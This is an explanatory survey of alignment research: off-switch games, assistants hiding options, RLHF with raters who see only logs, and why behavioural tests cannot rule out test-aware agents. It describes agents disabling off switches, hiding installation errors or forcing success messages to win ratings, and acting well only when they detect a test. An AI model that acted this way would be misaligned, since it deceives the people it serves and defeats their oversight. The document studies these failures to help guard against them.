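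The person and the assistant could also earn 10.5 without interference if the person used today's choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", so the example is consistent with the theorem about whole policies. But few people would think of choosing a computer that way, and if the person takes the better option, the assistant's best response is to interfere. Letting the assistant send messages to the person doesn't help, because the person holds the information the assistant lacks. When both can send messages, some optimal pair of policies has no interference, even if the person makes each choice for its immediate reward. The assistant could ask about GPUs, although Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be a burden if there were many decisions.

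### Making a choice easier

An assistant may also have reason to hide information from a person who makes mistakes, even if neither side has private information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person must choose between two options for a computer command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the right option and its value, or a summary, which gives only the right option.

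Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the manual, they face a gap of 7 in half of cases and choose correctly in 99.9% of those. In the other half they face a gap of 1 and choose correctly in only 73%, so their expected reward is 3.86. With the summary, the right option is always worth 4 on average, so they choose correctly 98.2% of the time and their expected reward is 3.93. Hiding the stakes helps because the person makes more mistakes when they know the stakes are low.

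This incentive depends on how rational the person is. A perfectly rational person would earn 4 with either text. At β = 0.1, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because someone this erratic benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that more information is never worse when β is close enough to zero. For large β, they find that hiding information helps if the information would show only how much better the best option is, but not if it could change which option is best. They describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but the calculation does not include length. The effect comes entirely from the assumption that people err more when options are close in value. If leaving out the stakes makes people more careless, the summary's advantage could disappear.

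### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game to measure how much an assistant gains or loses by hiding options. Each of five products has a value equal to the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products from the person, starting with those it expects to be worst. The simulated person then chooses from the rest with Boltzmann errors, using only the numbers they can see.

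When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for them. With a more rational person, each hidden product also wasted some of what the person knew. If the person never errs and the assistant sees two of the second numbers, the exact expected value is 1.333 with nothing hidden, 1.352 with one product hidden and 1.208 with four hidden. When the assistant had no private observations, hiding anything reduced the reward. The more it could see, the more it gained from hiding products. The experiment measured incentives in one artificial game, with 30,000 simulated rounds per setting and no human subjects. It doesn't show whether trained assistants hide things for these reasons.

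### The off-switch game

An assistant can leave the person out of a decision by hiding an option or by acting before they can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the second case with a single action that is worth U to the person. The assistant can take the action immediately, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the assistant off. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it.

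For the deletion of the old backups, with its 0.8 chance of earning 10 and 0.2 chance of losing 30, acting at once was worth 2. A rational person would allow the deletion only if it were good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The general formula for the gain from waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] },

which here is the smaller of 8 and 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks that the action could be either good or bad. So with a rational person who knows U, the assistant never has a reason to disable its off switch.

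People who make mistakes weaken this incentive. If the assistant is 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.6. Waiting for a person who gives the wrong answer one time in ten is worth only 8.88, so the assistant acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

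Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The last term is the assistant's expected loss if the switch went off at random. The first term makes up for this loss if the assistant is uncertain enough and the person responds strongly enough to how good the action is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers all beliefs and all patterns of human error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics. It criticises the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula as typically unrealistic.

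Designers can't fix the problem by making an assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant that was less sure than its evidence warranted had more reason to wait but was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also note that the assistant in their model can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

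### The File Deletion Game

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each side its own observation of the state. As before, the assistant acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the person allows the action or stops it.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth

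| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, saying yes has an average payoff of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so the person says no. On version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so the person says yes. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

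Suppose instead the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code now runs on both versions, and the person still says no to modern code on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair, so an assistant that fully shares the person's goal will sometimes act without giving a perfectly rational person the chance to stop it. It does so half the time, and in half those cases the code fails to delete the files.

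If the assistant could say which code it has, the person would approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2. The assistant could then ask every time at no loss. Asking every time also loses nothing whenever the assistant's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state to what the person observes. The person can then always decide at least as well as the assistant, even if neither knows the full state. If the person's observations are redundant instead, the assistant never needs to ask.

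### More information, less deference

It would be natural to expect an assistant to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can defer less. They change the game so that there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

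If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, they should say no on version 1 and yes on version 2. The assistant does best to ask every time, and the payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If the person can see the full number, always asking yields a payoff of 7/6, with the person saying no only on version 1.0. If the assistant instead runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, the code runs in every case except the one that costs 5, and the payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3. Seeing the full number therefore makes a better plan possible, but that plan requires the assistant to ask less often.

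Taking information away from the assistant can also lower the payoff. In another example, an assistant offering to fix bugs asks first unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Giving the assistant a limited channel to the person can have the same effect as making the person better informed. In one game that Garber and colleagues construct, the assistant can make three observations, two rare with high stakes and one common with low stakes. If it can't send messages, it always asks the person, and the payoff is 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it tells the person which rare case has come up and acts without asking in the common case, which raises the payoff to 9.75. If each rare case has a probability of 1%, the assistant now asks only 2% of the time. Only with a third message can it report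 every observation and go back to always asking, for a payoff of 10.25.

Garber and colleagues find that giving the person better information can reduce deference even when the person infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asks. It can also reduce the payoff. In one game, such a person earns 1/2 with the assistant's help when their observation is coarser, but only 1/3 when it is finer. An assistant that could choose what this person sees would have a reason to show them less, which is a form of observation interference.

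### What the results assume

The assistant and the person receive the same payoff in all of these games. Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game mistakenly values a crash at +1 instead of −5. It would then run all code without asking, since it expects to gain from both types of code. The person's true payoff would average 0.5, half what they would get with an assistant that always asks.

Both players also know the rules of the game and all the probabilities in it. If 90% of computers run version 2.0 but the assistant still believes that half do, it will keep running legacy code without asking, at an average loss of 0.6. This policy loses on average whenever more than three quarters of computers run version 2.0.

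Neither off-switch game penalizes the assistant for asking. If there were a penalty, an assistant that was sure enough of its action would go ahead without asking, even if the person were rational. Both games also last a single round. Garber and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that assistants may have further reasons to avoid shutdown when the interaction continues.

Finally, the results describe optimal play, which is hard to compute. Solving partially observable assistance games is NEXP-hard in general, so no fast method works in every case. Garber and colleagues show that the off-switch version is easier but still NP-complete, and no one knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems. A real assistant may therefore behave differently from the optimal one. The incentives still matter, because a particular decision to interfere can be easy even in a complicated environment.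 For example, an assistant that has worked out which versions of CUDA are compatible needs no further calculation to see that it should hide the others.

### Optimal in the model and safe to build

In these results, a policy pair is "optimal" if it earns the most under the model's payoffs. Garber and colleagues warn that such payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, so an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise them may still be a cause for concern. The same limitation applies when an assistant interferes with what the person sees. Removing incompatible versions of CUDA is ideal for a person who only wants one that works today. Someone who planned to upgrade their other software would want to know about the missing versions, but the model doesn't include such a person. Labelling the incompatible versions would help both. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems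 could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

An assistant with the right goal can have reason to hide information or act without being asked, so neither behavior is always evidence of a bad goal. But a user who sees only the shortened list can't tell whether the assistant that produced it has the right goal.

Whether a developer should choose the optimal assistant or one that always asks depends on how likely the assistant's payoffs are to be wrong. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always asks earns 0.75 less on average than the optimal assistant when the payoffs are right. If the payoffs may mistakenly value a crash at +1, always asking is better only when the chance of this mistake exceeds 60%. If the true payoff of a crash is −50 instead of −5, both assistants earn the same as before when the payoffs are right, but an assistant that values a crash at +1 loses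 10.75 on average. Always asking is then better when the chance of the mistake exceeds 6%.

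## Theory of training on ratings from people who see part of the outcome

The assistants in these games start with a reward function, but a language model acquires its goals in training, often from the ratings of people who saw only part of what it did. Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF teaches an agent under those conditions, and how much of the reward function a learner could recover by taking the raters' limited view into account.

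They start with raters who see everything. A trajectory is the sequence of states s = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T) that the agent passes through in one run. Its return is the total reward along the way,

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵀR(s_T),

where γ is the discount factor. A Boltzmann-rational rater who sees two full trajectories chooses between them according to the difference in their returns. Each difference gives a different choice probability, so a learner that knows the probability can work back to the difference. With enough comparisons, the learner knows how far apart any two trajectories are, which fixes G up to an added constant. Joar Skalse and others proved this in 2023. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so under these assumptions the comparisons contain everything the learner needs to find the best policy.

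### How good a trajectory looks

Now suppose the rater sees only an observation of each state. Let O(s) be the sequence of observations that trajectory s produces. A rater who sees the sequence o assigns probability B(s | o) to trajectory s having produced it. These probabilities make up the belief matrix B, which has a row for each possible sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives a list whose entry (B·G)(o) is the return the rater expects after seeing o. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater compares these expected returns and makes Boltzmann errors as before. The beliefs can be any probability distributions, whether or not the rater reached them by Bayes' rule.

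Ordinary RLHF ignores B. It treats every choice as a comparison of the trajectories themselves, so with unlimited data it infers, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

G_obs is how good the trajectory looks to the rater. The best policy by this measure has the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the trajectories the policy produces. The person wants the policy with the highest J, the average of G.

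In the nightly backup example from the first section, if an intact backup is worth 1 and a corrupt one 0, J is the share of backups that are intact and J_obs is the owner's average belief that the backup is intact. An agent that skips the backup and forces the success message has a J of 0 and a J_obs of 0.947.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own E⁺ and E⁻. Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

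- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher and so is J_obs. The rater overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower and so is J. The rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent achieves less.

Neither definition requires intent. An agent that runs the backup and forces the message commits deceptive inflation relative to one that leaves the message alone, even if the cause is a badly written script. On 10% of nights instead of 5%, the owner gives a corrupt backup a 0.947 chance of being intact, so E⁺ doubles from 0.047 to 0.095 and J_obs rises from 0.9 to 0.947. J stays at 0.9, but this still counts as deceptive inflation because the definition doesn't require any loss of real value.

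Overjustification does require a loss. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they never discuss the next steps.

Theorem 4.5, the central result, shows that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways this kind of training can go wrong if each state always produces the same observation. A policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show at least one of them when compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

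The proof takes a few lines. At least one of the two errors is zero for any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, so E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. If E⁺ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If E⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has also fallen.

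The theorem therefore classifies failures without predicting how often they happen or how severe they are. Under the theorem, training can also favour a bad policy that looks worse than it is. Suppose a rater can't tell outcome A, worth 10, from outcome B, worth −100, and thinks them equally likely, so both are rated −45. A third outcome, worth 6 but rated 5, will beat A in training. Lang and colleagues say the same problems affect direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

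### Installing software for a rater who reads the log

The main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* is an agent that installs Nvidia drivers, which is worth 1 to the person rating it, and can then try to install CUDA. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The person sees only a log. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages but keep success messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, for the annoyance of not being told.

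After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers went in, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let h be the probability that a rater who sees this log gives to a hidden failure, and let p be the chance that CUDA installs successfully. The agent's options after installing the drivers are then worth

| Option | True average return (J) | How it looks to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
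| Stop | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + h(5 + r)) |

If p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, logging errors is best, with a true return of 3.5, compared with 3 for hiding them. But hiding errors appears to the rater to return 4.5, so training teaches the agent to hide them.

The rater's suspicion determines which command the agent learns to use. The two installation commands differ only when the installation fails. A failure in the log brings the total to 1 − 5 = −4, while a log with no mention of CUDA looks like 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better when

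h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If the rater dislikes hidden failures much more (r = 20), the threshold falls to 20%. Lang and colleagues checked this by running ordinary RLHF on the choices of a simulated rater, with p = 0.5 and a range of values for r and h. The learned behaviour switched exactly at the threshold the formula gives.

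Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. When p is below 1/3, the agent should stop after the drivers rather than attempt the installation. But no value of h teaches it to stop, because hiding errors always looks better to the rater. It looks the same as stopping if the installation fails and much better if it succeeds. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and h = 0.9, the rater estimates the return at −4.4 for stopping, −2.86 for hiding errors and −2.5 for logging them. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to log the result, because otherwise the rater would suspect it of having hidden a failure. Compared with stopping, the true return falls from 1 to −2.5 while the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, which is overjustification.

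In a companion example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping after Python, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1. The default setting logs only failures, so if the log ends with Python, the person can't tell whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. A verbose setting logs successes too, but the person then has to put up with a long log, which lowers the value of a success to 4. If success and failure are equally likely, the expected value is 2 with the default setting, 1.5 with the verbose one and 0 for stopping.

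Let d be the rater's probability that silence means success. To the rater, stopping then appears to be worth 5d and the verbose setting 1.5. If d is above 0.3, the agent learns to stop after Python and let the rater assume that it did the rest. Below 0.3, it learns to use the verbose setting to show that it did the work. It never learns to use the default setting, which produces the same silence as stopping except when it visibly fails. The experiments matched this prediction in all but four of the combinations tried. In those four, the agent used the verbose setting when it was predicted to stop.

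An agent can also learn to conceal things it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, chance decides whether a run starts in a bad state or a good one, and the two look alike. An agent that starts in the bad state may skip a useful step because it would show the rater where the run began. An agent that starts in an unusually good state may take a harmful step to show the rater that it did.

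### What feedback reveals when the rater's belief is known

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes the rater sees everything. A learner that knew B could do better, since it could treat each choice as a comparison between the rater's beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much such a learner could work out about G from unlimited feedback.

Some changes to G never affect the rater's choices. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every function on trajectories whose average is zero under each of the beliefs the rater might hold. Adding one of these functions to G leaves every expected return, and so every choice, as it was. But the learner also knows that returns come from adding up rewards for states. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns, its image, im Γ, contains all the return functions that can arise in this way. Theorem 5.2 says that a return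 function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains nothing but the zero function, feedback from a partial view determines G as well as feedback from a full view would.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and values both at 10. A reward function that gives 20 to success with the error-hiding command and 0 to success with the ordinary one would lead the rater to exactly the same choices. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, an agent optimising that function would expect a reward of 8 from hiding errors and −1.5 from logging them, so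 it would hide them even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. A log that ends with Python again gives only an average, this time of the returns from stopping and from succeeding silently. But failures always appear in the log, and an attempt to install NumPy without Python always fails. The learner can therefore infer from the rater's choices how such a failure, with or without Python installed first, compares with doing nothing. The difference between the two comparisons is the value of having Python, which gives the return from installing Python and stopping. Since d is known, the learner can subtract that return's share from the average and find the value of a silent success.

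Timing can also remove ambiguity. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look identical, one of which tends to last longer. The rater thinks one state is more likely than the other after a short silence, but thinks both are equally likely after a long one. The learner therefore gets two different averages of the same two rewards, which is enough to solve for both.

When several reward functions fit the feedback, a learner that models the rater's belief can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose that A and B are each worth 0 and look the same, while C is worth 1 and looks different. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses C. If the rater thinks A and B are equally likely, the feedback also fits a reward function that gives A a value of 10 and B a value of −10, and a learner that models the rater's belief and adopts that function would choose A. Theorem 5.2 gives no way to choose among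 the reward functions that fit. Lang and colleagues leave that to future work, along with ways for an agent to act cautiously while several still fit.

### Errors in the belief matrix

Nobody will know a real rater's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where the ambiguity vanishes and the learner uses a slightly wrong matrix, which differs from B by at most a small amount ρ. If the learner picks the return function G̃ that best fits the feedback, then

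‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where the bars measure the size of a function and Q depends on how well B separates different return functions. The same bound applies to the error in the estimated value of any policy.

In another of the paper's examples, two actions are worth −1 and 2, but the rater's view is blurred and they are only two-thirds sure which one they saw. The actions therefore appear to be worth 0 and 1. A learner that uses the correct probability divides the apparent gap of 1 by 2/3 − 1/3 and recovers the true gap of 3. If it used 70% instead, it would divide by 0.4 and get 2.5, which still puts the actions in the right order.

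Errors in the learner's assumption about how sure the rater is matter more when the rater can barely tell the actions apart. If the rater were 51% sure, the true gap of 3 would look like 0.06. A learner that assumed 52% would divide by 0.04 and infer a gap of 1.5, half the true value. At 50% the two actions look the same and the learner can't recover the gap.

The guarantee is also much looser than these errors suggest. For a rater who is two-thirds sure, Q is 981. A sharper version of the bound, which applies when the belief matrix has an inverse, replaces Q with 18. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that a slight error in the belief matrix doesn't make the method fail.

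### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF and a learner given the true belief matrix on the CUDA and NumPy examples. A simulated rater supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. Each learner fitted a reward for every state, and a standard algorithm then found the best policy for those rewards. The extra penalty r was 1 throughout. In each case, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

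| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about silence | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

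Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner with the belief matrix found it in three of four cases. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The other two successes were in the NumPy cases, where the theory had already guaranteed the result. The tests confirm that the method works in practice when the learner is given the exact beliefs of a rater who fits the model, but they aren't evidence that anyone could find out a real person's beliefs well enough to use it.

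A developer might also have trouble recognising the improvement. In the CUDA case with a 10% chance of success, stopping is the best policy but looks 5.4 worse than it is. The rater would rate an agent that stops lower than the one ordinary RLHF produces, so a developer who compared the two methods by their ratings would pick the wrong one.

Lang and colleagues mention two approaches that don't require modelling raters' beliefs. Developers could pay to give raters a full view of some runs and combine those ratings with cheaper ones based on a partial view. The disk's owner could do this by occasionally restoring a backup. Raters could also query the model about what they can't see, if there were a reliable way to extract the information it has.

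### Small examples and imperfect raters

These examples are tiny. The CUDA problem has eight trajectories and five possible logs, while a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and print thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues say they kept the examples simple to isolate the cause of deception, and expect the same effect inside larger systems. Theorem 4.5 doesn't depend on the examples, because it applies to every finite environment with deterministic observations. However, it describes the policy that scores best on the learned measure after unlimited feedback, and real training may stop well short of that. Studies with human raters are needed to find out how often raters are trusting enough to reward a hidden failure.

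A more basic objection is that people don't hold beliefs of this kind or calculate expected returns from them. Lang and colleagues agree that their rater is unrealistic, but they expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

They support this with an example in which no way of rating would help. Suppose an agent has three actions. A leads to an outcome worth 0 and B to one worth 1. C leads to an outcome worth 10 nine times out of ten, and otherwise to the same outcome as A. C is best, with an average of 9, but its good outcome looks exactly like the outcome of B, so raters must treat the two alike. If they prefer these outcomes to the outcome of A, training favours B, because B always produces one of them and C does so only 90% of the time. If they prefer the outcome of A, training favours A. The agent doesn't learn to choose C in either case.

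This answers the objection for ordinary RLHF, because the failure comes from missing information and would remain if raters were more or less rational. It defends the remedy less well, because the remedy requires the learner to know B. In the CUDA problem, B is a matrix with 40 entries. But a task with 100 steps that can each succeed or fail has 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories, and no rater has a belief about the probability of each one.

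### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball or a proof is correct. Each trajectory has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees, weighted by how much the person likes each feature. The person's rating is the same weighted sum, but it uses the degrees they believe the trajectory has instead of the actual ones.

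Their main illustration is a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp and got a good rating. A learner given the raters' beliefs could attribute the good rating to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position. The model also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who reads every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

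Suppose a rater cares about whether a program is fast and whether it is secure. After one report, they believe a program is fast but not secure, and rate it 3. After another, they believe a program is both, and rate it 8. The learner can infer that speed is worth 3 and security 5. But if the rater believes after every report that a program has either both qualities or neither, the learner can infer only that the two together are worth 8. More generally, Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity vanishes if the rater's beliefs are varied enough that, in combination, they cover every mixture of features that can occur.

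This model requires far fewer numbers than a belief matrix over trajectories, but the learner still needs to know which features the rater thinks in terms of, how strongly the rater believes each one is present after each observation, and how strongly each is actually present in every trajectory. In the proof example, that includes whether the proof is correct.

Lang and Forré therefore look for substitute models that don't match the rater's exactly. A substitute covers the true model if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it in place of the true model. One way to show coverage is to find a linear translation from the substitute's features to the rater's that respects the rater's beliefs. They suggest building substitutes from the internal representations of large pretrained models, since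 other researchers have found linear maps from such representations to features people can interpret. They call this proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

### Values that never reach the ratings

Something a rater cares about may be entirely hidden from them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses what happens when an AI system optimises a proxy that omits attributes important to a person. Lang and colleagues point out that such a proxy could result from basing a reward function on a person's beliefs about a world they only partly see.

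In the feature model, this can happen when no report ever changes the rater's belief about security. Security then adds the same amount to every rating, which cancels out in every comparison, so ordinary RLHF gives it no weight. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between making a program fast and making it secure. If each extra hour on speed makes the program look a little better, training will push the agent to spend all ten hours on speed, even if one hour on security would have been worth more to the person than the last five on speed. Modelling the rater's beliefs doesn't help here, because ratings that never vary with security carry no information about its value.

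### When the learner cannot see the state either

So far, the learner has known exactly what happened in each run, and only the rater's view has been limited. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that doesn't see the state. It has a record of observations and actions, and people's preferences between runs. It first estimates a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations each state produces. It then uses this model to compute a belief about the state at each step, and fits a reward function to the preferences as if those beliefs were correct.

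Attaching rewards directly to observations instead of beliefs would make the learner simpler, but it could lose relevant history. Two users can type the same message after different conversations and want different things, yet a reward that depends only on the latest message would be the same for both. Accurate beliefs can preserve the difference, but every belief update uses the estimated model and so adds a new error to the earlier ones.

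Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these errors stay under control if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P and κ_Φ are numbers between 0 and 1. κ_P is high if the same action leads to similar next states wherever the agent starts, so that the influence of earlier states fades quickly. κ_Φ is high if different states produce similar observations. The theorem limits the expected error in the belief after t steps to (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) times a quantity that grows with the error in the estimated model. For example, if κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the multiplier stays below 2 for any number of steps.

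The condition is hard to meet in the setting that motivates the work. A user's goal normally stays the same from one message to the next, so a state with one goal rarely leads to a state with another. As a result, κ_P is close to zero and α is about 1 or more. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the belief is accurate, though it may still be, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

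The error in the learned reward then has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more of them. The second comes from the inaccurate beliefs, and more comparisons can't remove it while the learner keeps the same model of how the hidden state behaves. The third comes from a term that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons barely distinguish between features. An assistant that has to guess a user's goal from their messages, and whose user reads only its final answer, faces both this problem and the one that Lang and colleagues describe, but neither analysis covers that combination.

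## What passing a test can prove about an agent's goal

A developer who suspects that training has rewarded hidden failures can test the finished agent before releasing it. The tester can check everything that happened in the test, for instance by restoring every backup, which would be impractical in ordinary use. But the test covers only a sample of the situations the agent will meet.

### What a clean record shows

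Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time. It then gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that fails more often than this has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent goes on to do 10,000 jobs a day, that still allows 100 failures a day, and it would take 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one.

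The bound holds only if the test runs resemble the runs in deployment, as they would if the tester drew them at random from real jobs, and the agent behaves the same way in both. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated what can happen otherwise. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava on a ten-by-ten grid. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava with or without the guardrails. Another also has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and risks a shortcut when it sees too few guardrails.

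In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time. The second agent's eight test failures put the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 0.014%, but its rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times that. An agent can also fail like this without a hidden objective. Santos-Grueiro describes one that learned to use the guardrails to find its way and goes wrong without them.

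### How far a pass should change a belief

Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, and a 90% chance that it always behaves well. If the first kind of agent always detects tests, both kinds pass every time, so the tester's estimate stays at 10% after any number of passes.

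Now suppose a conditional agent misses one test in ten, and misbehaves half the time when it does. It passes each test with probability 0.95, and 50 independent tests with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. After 50 passes, the probability that the agent is conditional is

(0.1 × 0.077) / (0.1 × 0.077 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0085,

or 0.85%.

The tests have to be independent for this to work. If all 50 use the same template, the agent may either recognise the whole batch or miss the whole batch:

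| How a conditional agent detects tests | Chance that it passes all 50 | Tester's belief after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 10% |
| Misses one test in ten, independently | 7.7% | 0.85% |
| Misses the whole batch one time in ten | 90% | 9.1% |

The simple bound would mislead a tester even in the second row. Fifty clean runs give an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, and a conditional agent does fail only 5% of the time in tests. But in deployment, where there are no tests to detect, it misbehaves half the time. The Bayesian calculation accounts for this, but it requires a prior and an estimate of how often the agent recognises a test, which the tester has to measure separately.

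### Agents that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro generalises the first row of the table into a theorem. Let h be the history of an interaction, and let z be any information the agent has that correlates with being in a test, such as the wording of its instructions. An agent of type θ takes action a with probability π_θ(a | h, z). The theorem assumes that

- the tester sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories, H_E;
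- some of the possible types of agent can let their behaviour depend on z;
- two types, θ and θ′, behave identically on H_E and differently on some other histories.

Then no test confined to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′ by behaviour alone, so the agent's type is not identifiable. The probability of any record the test could produce depends on how likely the tester was to ask each question and how likely the agent was to give each answer. Both types answer in the same way, so each record is equally likely under either, and no method of reading the records does better than guessing, however many times the tests are repeated.

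The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If that holds, the second is unnecessary, because the two types could differ on an untested history for reasons unrelated to testing. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. To escape it, a tester needs some reason to believe that an agent like θ′ isn't a realistic possibility. To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow one rule when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced deployment, though rewording the announcements made this switching unreliable.

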